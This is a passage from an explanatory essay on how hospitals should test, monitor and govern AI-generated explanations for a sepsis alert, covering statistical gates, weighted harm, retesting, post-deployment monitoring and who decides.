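The observed rise of 2 points fails and the rise of 1.5 points passes, though both are below the limit of 5, because the second study is more precise. Its interval, from −1 to 4, is half as wide as the other, from −3 to 7, which takes about four times as many judgements. If nurses who see no explanations accept 30% of false alerts, and each nurse judges ten, the narrower interval could require around 500 nurses in each group. A crossover design might need about 240 in total, though each would judge 20 false alerts. The supplier or a network of hospitals would normally run either study.

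Like the earlier criteria, the gate needs a limit on how many more true alerts nurses dismiss, and the explanation should already have passed tests of faithfulness. Even then, a pass shows only that any increase in dismissed true alerts is probably tolerable. The explanation may still not help, and the hospital may still prefer a simpler screen.

A fixed limit can also block an explanation that does more good than harm. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 alerts, of which 200 are true. With the score alone, nurses act on 85% of the true alerts and 30% of the false ones. With the explanation, they act on 95% and 36%. The explanation fails because acceptance of false alerts has risen by 6 percentage points, which is over the limit. Yet nurses now miss 10 patients instead of 30, while making 48 more unnecessary calls. If an unnecessary call counts as 1 point of harm and a missed patient as 20, total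 harm falls from 840 points to 488.

Clinicians who would accept this trade-off should define the gate in terms of weighted harm from the start, because once the results are in, it is easy to choose weights that favour whatever the hospital has already paid for.

### After a failure

Redesign makes sense when the evaluators know what went wrong. If interviews show that nurses took a fast pulse as proof of sepsis in patients who had just had surgery, designers could list the recent surgery next to the pulse. The evaluators then have to retest the new version with alerts that the designers haven't used to improve it.

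More data are worth collecting when the observed rise is below the limit but the interval extends beyond it. If the rise stayed at 2 points, the interval would have to shrink from 5 points on either side to less than 3, which takes nearly three times as many judgements in total. Evaluators should plan any extension before the study begins and adjust the analysis for it. If they kept adding nurses and checking the result until the explanation passed, they would be more likely to approve a harmful one by chance.

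The hospital can release the score alone only if nurses do well enough with it and the law and the supplier's approval allow the change. Otherwise it should hold back the whole system. With the score, it could also show the patient's latest measurements and their times, without presenting them as the reasons for the score. Nurses could then still spot a mistyped temperature, but the hospital would have to check that they didn't mistake the list for an explanation.

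### When to test again

A new version of the model is the most common reason to retest. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) warns that explanations may vary substantially with the random seed, a number that sets the starting point for training. A retrained model could be just as accurate but give different reasons. Before involving nurses, evaluators can run both versions on the same 500 past alerts, compare the top three reasons for each alert and repeat the deletion tests. If the reasons nearly always match, the earlier result can stand. If staff orders begin to appear as reasons, nurses should test the display again.

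A new site needs at least a local check. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) calls for hospitals to validate models locally and repeatedly instead of relying on one test elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to explanations. On a ward where staff enter temperatures hours late, an explanation that cites "high temperature" may describe a fever that has already gone. The hospital could run the software for a few weeks without showing staff its output to find such problems, then watch a small group of its own nurses use the display.

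New users may react differently to the same text. In the skin diagnosis experiment in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did, so a result from one group may not hold for another. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* describes students and trainees as the group most vulnerable to over-reliance and loss of skill. If only experienced nurses took part in the study, the hospital should run a new comparison before student nurses act on the alert without supervision.

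Changes to the software's settings matter too. If the hospital lowers the alert threshold to catch more sepsis, a larger share of alerts will probably be false, and a small rise in acceptance will lead to more unnecessary treatment than the committee allowed for.

### What to monitor in use

EASA's *Concept Paper* asks applicants to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, then use operational data to check whether the system remains safe. For the sepsis alert, a panel could review a random sample of accepted and dismissed alerts each month, along with every case in which a patient developed sepsis after a nurse dismissed an alert. The software could log how quickly nurses responded and whether they opened the explanation, and could repeat the deletion tests on recent patients.

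The hospital might decide to investigate if nurses accept more than 35% of false alerts over three months. The explanation wouldn't necessarily be the cause, since a new group of nurses or a change in the model could have the same effect. For comparison, the hospital could introduce the explanation ward by ward in random order, so that some wards would have only the score for the first few months. For rare errors, it could add faulty outputs to regular simulator training, as an air traffic control company might.

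EASA also suggests that users might be able to switch off an AI function when its errors become distracting. A hospital should ask its supplier for a separate switch for the explanations. Without one, nurses who found a fault in the explanations would have to either tolerate it or lose the alerts as well.

### Who should decide?

The supplier has the most data and should usually pay for the main study, but it also has the most to gain from passing. A vote among users would be no safer than relying on the supplier. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study were generally positive about AI, yet they accepted most of the wrong predictions they saw.

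In a hospital, a patient-safety committee that includes ward nurses and doctors could decide, together with a statistician who had no part in the design. The committee should set the limits before the study and see every result, including those from versions that failed. For the conflict-resolution adviser, the air traffic company's safety department could do this with working controllers, and the aviation authority could review the evidence. EASA's *Concept Paper* requires some objectives to be satisfied "with independence" when a component is critical enough, and an explanation that controllers act on within seconds is a good candidate for the same requirement.

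Committees may meet only once a month, which is too slow if the explanations start showing false reasons overnight. The senior nurse or control-room supervisor on duty should be able to switch them off immediately, but only the committee should be able to switch them back on.
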